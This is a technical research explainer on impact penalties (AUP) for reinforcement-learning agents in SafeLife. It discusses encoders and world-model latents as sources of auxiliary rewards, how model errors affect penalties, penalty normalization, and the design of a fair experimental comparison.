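AUP penalizes what is nearly an advantage, but it compares the action with the no-op and uses the best policy for each reward. Features that are good for zero-shot learning should therefore also make the auxiliary values respond strongly to the agent's actions, which rules out a penalty that is always near zero.

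But the theory averages squared advantages over everything the reference policy does. Suppose an irreversible accident happens in one of every 10,000 actions and changes a value by 33, about the maximum in SafeLife for rewards between 0 and 1. It adds $33^2/10{,}000 \approx 0.11$ to the average, less than the 0.25 added by ordinary steps that change the value by 0.5. The features that do best on this average could therefore still describe accidents badly if they describe movement well.

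Orthonormality is also worth borrowing because it makes every feature vary by the same amount over the data. This prevents the reward from mostly following whichever feature has the largest scale.

Zero-shot scores don't depend on a reward's scale, because multiplying a reward by 0.01 leaves the best policy unchanged. The regression, like a linear probe, can also give a large weight to a feature with small values. Neither effect protects an impact penalty, which shrinks along with the reward.

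The benchmarks also avoid the risk of slow-feature collapse between levels, because each encoder trains on a single environment with a fixed layout. With SafeLife's eight levels, a Laplacian encoder with up to eight features could minimize its loss by identifying the level, without responding to anything the agent does. Forward-backward representations should have a similar bias, because a state in one level never leads to a state in another. As with contrastive encoders, comparing states within the same episode would probably help.

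All the environments in the 2023 comparison were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold in random ones. A Laplacian encoder could use some of its features to encode anything that drifts slowly by itself, such as the weather, and those features would add nothing to a penalty.

The largest gap is that the 2023 environments contain little that an agent could break. In the cheetah tasks, for example, the reward rises with forward or backward speed up to a target, so an encoder that tracked only speed could get a good score. If someone put a vase in the cheetah's path, running through it would not lower the reward unless it slowed the cheetah down.

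## Can a world model's latent state supply auxiliary rewards?

A world model's latent state can probably supply auxiliary rewards, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of AUP on one. A world model can also predict what would follow from an action and from doing nothing, so a penalty could compare the two outcomes several steps later. However, the model's errors would make the penalty less accurate. These errors are likely to be largest in unfamiliar states, and most kinds of damage lead to unfamiliar states.

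### How a latent world model works

A world model, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it, predicts the next state, observation and reward from the current state and an action. Dreamer is a well-known example that learns from images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It has four main parts:

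- A recurrent network updates a summary of the past, $h_t$, from the previous summary, latent features and action.
- An encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ and outputs latent features $z_t$.
- A transition network predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the image.
- A decoder rebuilds the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

In symbols, the first three are

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t \sim q(z_t\mid h_t, x_t),\qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

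Other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

A trained model can run without images by using the prediction $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$ and repeating the update. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls this imagined sequence a rollout and uses "trajectory" only for what happens in the real environment. Dreamer's policy network (the actor) and value network (the critic) learn mainly from 16-step rollouts that start from recorded situations. The critic's estimate at the last step replaces the rewards that would come after it.

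Some world models have no decoder. *LeWorldModel* learns only to predict its own next latent features. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only the quantities used in planning, such as rewards and values.

### From the latent state to a penalty

In a Dreamer-type model, $h_t$ and $z_t$ together form the latent state $s_t$, which can serve as $\phi$. An AUP penalty could then work as follows:

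1. Train the world model on recorded experience and freeze it.
2. Draw a weight vector $w$ and define the auxiliary reward $r_w = w\cdot s_t$.
3. Train an actor and a critic for $r_w$ entirely on rollouts. The critic supplies the auxiliary value $V_w$.
4. At each step of the real task, run the model forward from the current state, once with the agent's action and once with the no-op.
5. Penalize the difference between the two auxiliary values.

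The third step is plausible, since *Dr. Strategy* (2024) trained three policies using only rollouts from one world model. Each new auxiliary reward would need its own actor and critic, but no further experience in the real environment.

For a comparison $k$ steps ahead, let $s_k^a$ be the imagined state after the agent takes action $a$ and then waits, and $s_k^\varnothing$ the state after it waits throughout. The difference is

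$$D_k = \big|\mathbb{E}\,V_w(s_k^a) - \mathbb{E}\,V_w(s_k^\varnothing)\big|$$

With $k=1$, $\gamma D_k$ is the ordinary difference in Q-values. A larger $k$ helps when an effect takes time to appear. In the off-switch example, $D_1$ is small, but $D_2$ includes the full loss from shutdown. A learned world model could replace the perfect one that the 2019 gridworld agent used to look nine steps ahead.

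SafeLife needs this more than the gridworlds did because, as Turner points out, its chaos unfolds over time. Two actions can each change only one cell at first but have different later effects. Under the Game of Life's rules, if an agent deletes one cell of a two-by-two block, the empty corner has exactly three living neighbours, so the cell returns at the next step. If the agent instead adds a cell directly beside the block, making a row of three next to a row of two, the whole pattern dies after four steps.

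An accurate $V_w$ would already account for this, since it covers all future rewards. But rolling the model forward simplifies the critic's task, because the critic then only has to distinguish a board with a block from a board without one. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent stay frozen, so an agent that only waits would interfere with the sequence. The agent would therefore have to walk away during the rollouts, using the same moves in both branches.

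### What the latent state keeps

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes an ideal case in which the latent state is an exact belief state: the probability of every possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed. If the dynamics are also known, this belief state is enough to compute the best achievable value for any reward defined on the world's state. Trained models only approximate the belief state, and what they lose depends on the training objective.

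*MuDreamer* (2024) notes that reconstruction makes information about the observations pass through the model's hidden state. The Atari probes of pixel prediction suggested that models trained this way can still miss small objects. Dreamer also has a loss that makes latent features more predictable but less detailed. Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier world models needed a weak version of this loss for simple graphics where individual pixels matter, and a strong one for complex scenes. Dreamer's third version gives the loss a weight of only 0.1 and switches it off once it is small enough. That should suit SafeLife, whose graphics are simple, but the tests measured task performance, so they don't show whether the latent state keeps details irrelevant to the task.

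Some versions of Dreamer have an advantage for random rewards. Their $z_t$ consists of 32 one-hot variables with 32 classes each. If breaking a vase switches one variable to another class, and the reward weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the reward changes by 1/3 on average. So if some variable responds to the vase, its effect on the reward can't vanish just because its feature has a small scale.

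These latents are noisy, though. Dreamer samples each class from a distribution that is 1% uniform, so with 32 variables there is a 27% chance per step that at least one class comes from the uniform part. Computing $r_w$ from the class probabilities instead of the sampled classes would remove most of this noise.

Models trained only on reward and value are probably the worst choice for an auxiliary reward. If a vase has no effect on present or future task reward, such a model can give the same latent state to an intact vase and a broken one without increasing its loss. Kim observes that systems built for control have moved away from faithful reconstruction towards this kind of compression. As related evidence, the task reward itself failed as an auxiliary reward in SafeLife.

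Dreamer's latents are also trained on the task reward, but only partly. A designer training the model for an impact penalty could leave out the reward predictor.

The recurrent state can represent things that the current image doesn't show, which an encoder of single images can't do. If a robot breaks a machine and leaves the room, $h_t$ can still record that the machine is broken. It is uncertain how long $h_t$ retains this information. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may be why Dreamer finds diamonds only occasionally in Minecraft. Newer versions replace the recurrent network with a transformer or a structured state-space model, and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests all three designs.

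Memory could also cause false penalties. The agent's last action is a direct input to $h_t$, so $h_t$ can differ between the action and the no-op even when the world is the same. A reward defined on $h_t$ might then penalize the agent simply for acting. Comparing the two latent states several steps later should reduce this, if $h_t$ no longer encodes the action by then. A designer could also leave $h_t$ out of the reward, but this would discard some memory.

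### Can a network learn SafeLife's rules?

A rollout in SafeLife is only useful if the model has learned the Game of Life, which used to be surprisingly difficult. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks with just enough weights (25) to represent one step of the rules, and only about 5% learned it. For two steps at once, networks had to be at least four times the minimum width to succeed more than half the time, and for three or more steps even 24 times the minimum width was not enough. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) likewise reports that no minimal network learned three or more steps.

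Neural networks can now easily learn to predict the next board in the Game of Life. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the usual activation function with a quadratic whose coefficients the network learns, and all 128 training runs succeeded with 34 trainable parameters. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that LifeGPT, a larger general-purpose transformer, predicted the next board perfectly in 109 of 110 tests.

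Longer rollouts are a harder test because each prediction becomes the input for the next. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) counted a rollout as correct only if all 64 cells were right in all eight predicted frames. On the Game of Life, a standard convolutional network and standard transformers got every rollout right. A transformer that encoded positions along a single line got 39% right, with most of its errors at the edges where the board wraps around. Encoding rows and columns separately raised this to 100%.

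A diffusion model that generated all eight frames together scored 25%. In a separate test with a deeper network, generating the frames one at a time raised the score from 42% to 99.9% without changing any weights. This result is encouraging for Dreamer's rollouts, which also go one step at a time.

When the models had to infer new rules from eight observed frames, the convolutional network predicted 96% of cells correctly but completed only 19% of rollouts. A version that processed neighbouring frames together completed 99.7%. SafeLife's rules don't change between levels, so the results for known rules are more relevant.

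The rules alone are therefore no longer much of an obstacle. But these networks were given the exact grid, whereas a Dreamer-type model has to compress the board into its latent state, and SafeLife adds an agent, several colours and random spawners. Accuracy also has to be very high. If a model gets 99.9% of cells right and its errors are independent, only about 0.4% of nine-step rollouts on a 25-by-25 board will be error-free. Many errors are harmless, since a lone living cell added by mistake dies at the next step, but an extra cell beside a block can make the model predict the block's destruction.

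### How errors affect the penalty

Some errors cancel because they occur in both branches. If the model puts every object slightly too far to the left in both, the difference in value may hardly change. In robotic manipulation, *WhatIf* (2026) relies on the same effect to predict how changing an action would change the outcome.

Errors that occur only after damage don't cancel, and there is evidence that Dreamer-type models make them. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated-body tasks and compared 50-step rollouts with what the same actions did in the simulator. Rollouts that began in unusual states tended to drift towards familiar ones. The errors in body position grew while five separate prediction networks increasingly agreed with each other, so checking for disagreement, the usual test for an unreliable prediction, missed the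 problem. The models also overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues call the evidence for the drift qualitative, and their tasks didn't include anything the agent could break.

In an impact penalty, the equivalent would be a broken vase that mends itself in the rollout. Suppose a feature with a weight of 1 drops permanently from 1 to 0 when the vase breaks, and each imagined step has a 2% chance of wrongly restoring it. The loss in value is then $1/(1-0.98\gamma)$ when it should be $1/(1-\gamma)$:

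| Discount | True loss | Loss in the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (SafeLife) | 33 | 20 |
| 0.997 (Dreamer's default) | 333 | 44 |

Short rollouts don't solve this, because the critic's estimate at the end comes from the same faulty model. Dreamer also trains its critic on recorded experience, though with a lower weight. This training would help if the recordings contained broken vases.

Randomness also causes errors. If spawners make the auxiliary value vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent samples one independent rollout for each branch, the average penalty is 1.13 even for an action with no effect. Averaging 100 pairs of rollouts lowers it to 0.11. Using the same random events in both branches, as in the paired training data of *Look Back* (2026), would take less computation.

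An ordinary world model doesn't learn which random outcomes of different actions would occur together, though. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates this with an agent moving through hidden currents. Even after the result of one heading gives evidence about the actual current, the model predicts the results of other headings using an average current. This is tolerable for AUP, because its Q-values average over random events anyway.

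### Drift and cost

Dreamer trains its world model, actor and critic together, so an auxiliary reward defined on its latents would drift during training. Freezing the model prevents this but also stops it from learning about situations that the agent reaches only later. A compromise would be to define the reward with a frozen copy of the model and let a second model keep learning to predict both the environment and that reward.

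In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues spent a million steps in the environment on each auxiliary reward. A world model would simulate those steps instead, but the penalty would need more computation. Looking nine steps ahead in both branches, at each of the 3.9 million steps the agent spends on its task, takes about 70 million latent transitions, before any averaging over random events. SafeLife's simulator takes little computation to run, so a world model would probably make training slower there. The tradeoff looks better for a real robot, because its experience is slow to collect and its mistakes do physical damage.

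### The closest experiments

Safety researchers already use imagined rollouts to avoid harm that a designer has specified. In *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a Dreamer-type model learns to predict a cost as well as the reward. One version of the agent imagines many action sequences and checks which have a predicted cost within a limit. If there are enough of these, it favours the ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. SafeDreamer achieved nearly zero cost on various tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, including tasks with only camera input.

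This is good evidence that rollouts can guide an agent away from harm, but the cost signal also trains the latent state to represent the hazards, and an AUP agent has no such signal. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) deals with model errors by switching between planning and direct use of a policy. An impact penalty could fall back on an ordinary auxiliary Q-network when the model is unreliable, although Berger and colleagues' results suggest that unreliability is hard to detect.

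Recent work on separating the agent's effects from the world's own changes is closer to what AUP needs. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the world effect as the average change in latent features when the agent takes a null action, and the action effect as the remaining change. The null action is the same as AUP's no-op.

Adding gravity to a block-pushing task, so that the block slides even when the agent does nothing, cut *LeWorldModel*'s planning success from 94% to 32%. The model failed to reproduce the sliding accurately, and making 30% of the training frames null actions didn't help. This is a bad sign for a penalty that depends on predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. For example, if a push wedges the block against a wall, the block should slide away only in the prediction without the push, so a model that misses the sliding would also miss the effect of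 the push.

During training, DWM adds a second output that must stay the same when the action changes but differ between situations. Another loss keeps this output from overlapping with the action effect. Across three tasks with gravity or drift, planning success rose by an average of 13 percentage points for LeWorldModel and 10 for DINO-WM. The second output is never trained directly on the results of no-ops, so an impact penalty should probably use the improved model's prediction for the no-op rather than this output.

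The closest work to AUP in a world model is *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Its agent has a "self-imagination" module with an AUP-style penalty, but the module consists of Q-functions for random rewards, learned from real experience in small gridworlds. The penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from 4% to over 99% in one level and from 50% to 67% in another. It also stopped the agent from smashing a vat to free a person trapped inside, until Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for empathy.

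## What would a fair comparison have to control?

A fair comparison would give every encoder the same data, the same training budget and a penalty of similar strength, then measure how much reward each agent earns at a given level of side effects. The 2020 SafeLife experiment didn't compare its two sources of auxiliary reward this way, and no later experiment seems to have done so. The design below is therefore a proposal, based partly on research on other kinds of penalty.

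### Penalties in different units

Suppose encoder A gives auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, and encoder B gives the same rewards multiplied by ten. The two encoders contain the same information. A shortcut that earns the agent 1 point lowers the auxiliary value by 2 under A and by 20 under B. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.2 and 2, so the agent with encoder A takes the shortcut for a net 0.8, and the agent with encoder B avoids it because it would net −1. Encoder B looks safer, but encoder A with $\lambda = 1$ would give exactly the same agent, so the experiment would have compared two values of $\lambda$.

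In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues avoided this by dividing the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

If an action changes the auxiliary value by 2 under A, where the no-op is worth 20, and by 20 under B, where the no-op is worth 200, the fraction is 0.1 for both. Dividing by the no-op's value also gives $\lambda$ a fixed meaning. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction is 1 and the agent nets $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes, whatever the level or the auxiliary rewards. Without this division, as in SafeLife, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 means little unless we also know the encoder's units.

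Putting the old term back would only partly solve the problem, because it corrects for a constant factor in the rewards but not for a constant added to them. If encoder C outputs A's numbers plus 1, every auxiliary value rises by 33.3 at SafeLife's discount of 0.97. The shortcut still changes the value by 2, but that change as a fraction of the value falls from 0.1 to $2/53.3 \approx 0.04$. The term also requires positive rewards. A VAE's outputs are centred near 0, so the divisor could be close to zero, or it could be negative and turn the penalty into a bonus.

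Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, and they prove that the result then stays the same if the auxiliary reward is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. But the divisor is zero in any state where the mild action changes nothing, such as when it moves the agent into a wall. For comparing encoders, it is probably safer to divide each auxiliary reward's penalty by its own constant, the average penalty for ordinary moves over a fixed set of recorded states. A penalty of 1 then means "as large as a typical step" for every encoder. If several rewards shared one constant, the reward with the largest units would dominate the average.

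Standardizing each reward before training its Q-network would also help. A reward's size can affect how well the network learns its values, since settings such as the limit on gradient size stay the same across rewards.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tested how much reward scale matters for agents that must keep a known cost below a limit. Multiplying the task reward by 10 or 0.1 changed the course of training dramatically. When they rescaled the cost's influence on the policy at each update to equal the reward's at $\lambda = 1$, training was nearly identical across this hundredfold range.

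This method is less suitable for comparing encoders because it automatically strengthens weak penalties, including the pure noise from a collapsed encoder. Dividing by a constant close to zero has the same effect, so designers should check for collapse before normalizing.

### Comparing whole curves

Even after normalization, one value of $\lambda$ may suit one encoder and not another. Researchers can address this by training agents at many values of $\lambda$ and plotting reward against side effects for each encoder. Multiplying a penalty by a constant only moves agents along the curve, so the curve doesn't depend on the penalty's units as long as the range of $\lambda$ is wide enough.

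One end of the curve is the agent with no penalty, and the other is an agent that does nothing. *RLVP* (2026) illustrates the second extreme for penalties on breaking checkable rules. Agents trained on the penalty alone had zero task success in every run.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for eight robot tasks with a known cost, using 25 values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 and ten random seeds. They also compared a fixed $\lambda$ with two methods that adjust it during training, and found that the ranking depended on the cost limit. In one task, PID control, one of the two adjusting methods, had the lowest return of the three at a limit of 10 (41.3, against 43.4 for the fixed $\lambda$) and the highest at a limit of 25 (46.1 against 45.2). These gaps are smaller than the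 spread between runs, but they show how easily the ranking can change when methods are compared at only one cost limit.

SafeLife already has one curve of this kind. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with the state-change penalty at several values of $\lambda$. The table shows the share of the task completed and the share of green patterns disrupted.

| $\lambda$ | append-still, task | append-still, side effects | append-spawn, task | append-spawn, side effects |
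|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | – |

A useful baseline is an agent that tosses a coin before each episode and either acts without a penalty or stands still. This halves both its reward and its side effects, so a penalty is only useful if it does better. In append-still, a coin-tossing agent that completed 0.42 of the task would have a side effect score of about 0.31, while the penalized agent scores 0.21. In append-spawn, a coin-tossing agent that completed 0.29 would score about 0.16, while the penalized agent scores 0.23, so the penalty there is worse than randomly doing nothing. Each row is a single trained agent, so the exact numbers could easily change.

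### What to hold fixed

- **Exploration data.** Every encoder should train on the same recorded steps, or the comparison will partly measure the data. The recording has to include actions and the order of frames, which a VAE doesn't need but contrastive encoders, self-predictive encoders and world models do. A second dataset from a competent agent would show whether the ranking depends on random exploration.
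- **Latent size.** Side effects in SafeLife mostly rose with the number of latent features, so a 16-feature encoder shouldn't compete with a one-feature VAE. One feature is a bad common choice, because a self-predictive encoder may use it for a constant. Sixteen for all, with the one-feature VAE as an extra condition, seems reasonable. A fixed random projection could shrink a world model's much larger latent state to the same size.
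- **Weight vectors.** Each encoder should get the same number of auxiliary rewards, with weights from the same distribution. Weights centred on 0 avoid favouring high values of every feature. Several independent draws per encoder would show how much of its result was luck.
- **Steps for the auxiliary Q-function.** With equal steps, an encoder whose rewards are hard to learn will do worse, which is a real practical disadvantage. But it doesn't tell us whether the features themselves miss damage. A second run that trains each Q-function until it stops improving would separate the two.
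- **Total environment steps.** Agents with an auxiliary phase have less time for the task. The agent without a penalty should therefore have results both at the same number of task steps and at the same total.
- **Tuning effort.** Each encoder should get the same number of trial runs on the same task, which shouldn't be one of the tasks used for the final test.

The task learner also has to stay the same, since some algorithms partly cancel the effect of $\lambda$. GRPO, for example, runs a group of attempts at one task and standardizes their rewards within the group. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the other causes damage. The bad attempt's standardized score is $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$, whether its penalty was 2 or 200. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, and most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation. Sweeping $\lambda$ with such a learner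 could make every encoder look equally weak.

### A step budget

With the phases that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife (0.1 million steps for exploration, 1 million per auxiliary reward and 3.9 million for the task) as a starting point, the totals in millions of steps are:

| Source of auxiliary values | One reward | Eight rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-networks, each with its own experience | 5.0 | 12.0 |
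| Separate Q-networks that share 1 million steps | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Successor features of the random policy, exploration data only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Successor features with 1 million further steps | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Successor features for a library of four policies | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With a fixed total of 5 million steps, eight separate Q-networks would get only 125,000 steps each. Comparing a 12-million-step agent with an unpenalized agent that stopped at 5 million would be misleading, so the unpenalized agent needs a 12-million-step run too.

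The second row matters because successor features aren't the only way to avoid the extra experience. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues updated all 30 auxiliary Q-functions from the same steps. In SafeLife they used PPO, which learns from the current policy's experience, so each reward needed a separate run. A test of whether successor features save experience should therefore use shared Q-learning as its baseline. The table's figures also depend on 1 million shared steps being enough for eight rewards, which nobody has tested in SafeLife.

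### Checks before the task begins

Researchers could learn a lot about an encoder before training any agent on the task. They should report how much its outputs vary within single episodes as well as over the whole dataset, to catch slow-feature collapse.

Researchers should also report how well the agent learned the auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues plotted the auxiliary reward over time, but noted that its level isn't comparable between runs, so only the slope is informative. A better test is to start from many recorded states, follow the auxiliary policy, and compare the discounted reward it collects with the predicted value. At a discount factor of 0.97, the first 150 steps cover 99% of the total discount weight.

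The error that matters is the one in the difference between the values of an action and the no-op. A 2% error in a value of 20 is 0.4, which may be more than the whole effect of breaking something. If both values have the same error, it cancels; otherwise the difference between the errors goes into the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the difference in values directly, which would make this error easier to measure and perhaps smaller.

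The most informative check is probably to compare penalties for scripted actions. In SafeLife, a harmful script could kill a two-by-two block by placing a cell beside it. Harmless scripts could walk across open ground, delete a corner of a block when that corner will grow back, or disturb yellow cells near a spawner. A convenient summary is how often a randomly chosen harmful action gets a larger penalty than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful actions get penalties of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 and three harmless ones get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful action has the larger penalty in 8 of the 9 pairs, or 89%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

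This number doesn't depend on $\lambda$ or on the encoder's units, and it needs no task training, so screening many encoders with it would take little compute. The scripts use knowledge of what counts as damage, so designers who choose an encoder by its score on green blocks should also test the final agent on another kind of damage.

### Levels, baselines and seeds

The comparison needs both static and stochastic levels. In static levels, the state-change penalty is hard to beat because counting changed cells nearly copies the side effect score, so an encoder that does worse there may still be useful. An encoder that does worse than the penalty in levels with spawners probably isn't useful, because the penalty itself works badly there. In Wainwright and Eckersley's results for pruning with spawners, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ reduced disruption of green patterns only from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised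 disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. (About 0.1 of any yellow score is sampling noise.) The agent was destroying the new yellow cells to return the board to its starting state, which the green scores alone would not have shown.

SafeLife's navigation levels would test AUP's main theoretical advantage, that it penalizes reversible changes less. The agent only has to reach the exit, and it can walk through fragile green patterns or yellow ones that regrow. With no penalty, Wainwright and Eckersley's agent reached the exit 64% of the time. A state-change penalty of just 0.1 lowered this to 6.7% without reducing the damage. Turner and colleagues left these levels for future work.

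A fair comparison should also test agents on levels they haven't trained on, as Miret and colleagues did. SafeLife supplies 100 fixed benchmark levels of each type for this purpose. People can play them too, and Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* reports that AI agents fell far short of human safety when the leaderboard opened.

Adding sets of levels reduces noise more than adding random seeds. Suppose the side effect score varies with a standard deviation of 1 between sets of levels and 0.5 between runs on the same set. With eighteen runs spread over four sets, as in the 2020 experiment, the average has a standard error of about 0.52. One run on each of 18 sets takes the same computation and halves the standard error to about 0.26. Using the same sets for every encoder would reduce the noise further, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel.

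A full comparison of six encoders, with five values of $\lambda$, two tasks and ten sets of levels, would take 600 runs, or 4,800 GPU-hours at the 8 hours per run that Turner and colleagues reported. Reusing each encoder and its auxiliary Q-function for all five values of $\lambda$ would save some of that time, since neither depends on $\lambda$.

### Side effects change as training lengthens

An agent's side effects can change with more training, even without a penalty. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, trained PPO and DQN agents on append-still for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. They tested each on 13,000 episodes across 13 levels of difficulty. They report reward as a share of the maximum, and a side effect score of 1 corresponds to destroying every green cell.

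| Agent | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 5 million steps | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| DQN, 5 million | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.69 |

A fair comparison would have to control for training length. Doubling PPO's training from 5 to 10 million steps reduced its side effects by 26% and barely changed its reward. The VAE penalty reduced side effects by about as much in prune-still-easy. Burden and colleagues report the spread between episodes but not between training runs, so part of the drop from longer training could be chance. Still, the drop is large enough that the effect of unequal training could be mistaken for the effect of an encoder.

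The relation between skill and damage is also nonlinear. PPO's side effects were low in episodes where it earned almost nothing, rose until it earned about 40% of the maximum reward, and then slowly fell. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent does most damage when it only partly knows what to do. A penalty could therefore reduce side effects just by helping the agent learn faster, without responding to damage. The scripted actions would help to distinguish faster learning from a response to damage.

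Longer episodes tended to have more side effects. In append-spawn, the agent with the VAE penalty finished in 67% of the time PPO took, which may partly explain its lower side-effect score. Papers should report episode length alongside reward and side effects.

### Problems that a better encoder may not fix

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) divides the design of an impact penalty into three choices: what to compare the world with, how to measure the difference, and how heavily to weigh it. An encoder mainly affects the measurement, so a comparison of encoders should keep the other two choices the same.

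The stepwise no-op comparison has a drawback that no encoder removes. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless someone closes the door. If the penalty includes effects far enough in the future, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. A baseline in which the agent never acted would give it a reason, but would also encourage it to undo the results of its task. Lindner and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

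Chaotic environments make impact hard to measure. If every action changes the weather, every action looks like a large impact. The agent then does nothing unless $\lambda$ is low, and at a low $\lambda$ it may cause real damage. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences more accurately. Coarser features could help, so this is one of the few general problems where the choice of encoder might matter a lot. But Lindner and colleagues warn that chaos can show up in coarse features too. They suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two specific futures.

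The size of an impact also doesn't determine how harmful it is. In one example, an AI runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of $\lambda$ corrects this. Random weights on an encoder's features have the same limitation, because they don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Designers could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but they would again face the problem of specifying those values correctly.

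The useful range of $\lambda$ may also be very narrow. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its job, but with fixed steps they can skip the useful range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The width of this range is therefore worth reporting for each encoder. An encoder with a wide range might be the better choice outside a simulator, where each failed setting could break something, even if its best result is slightly worse.
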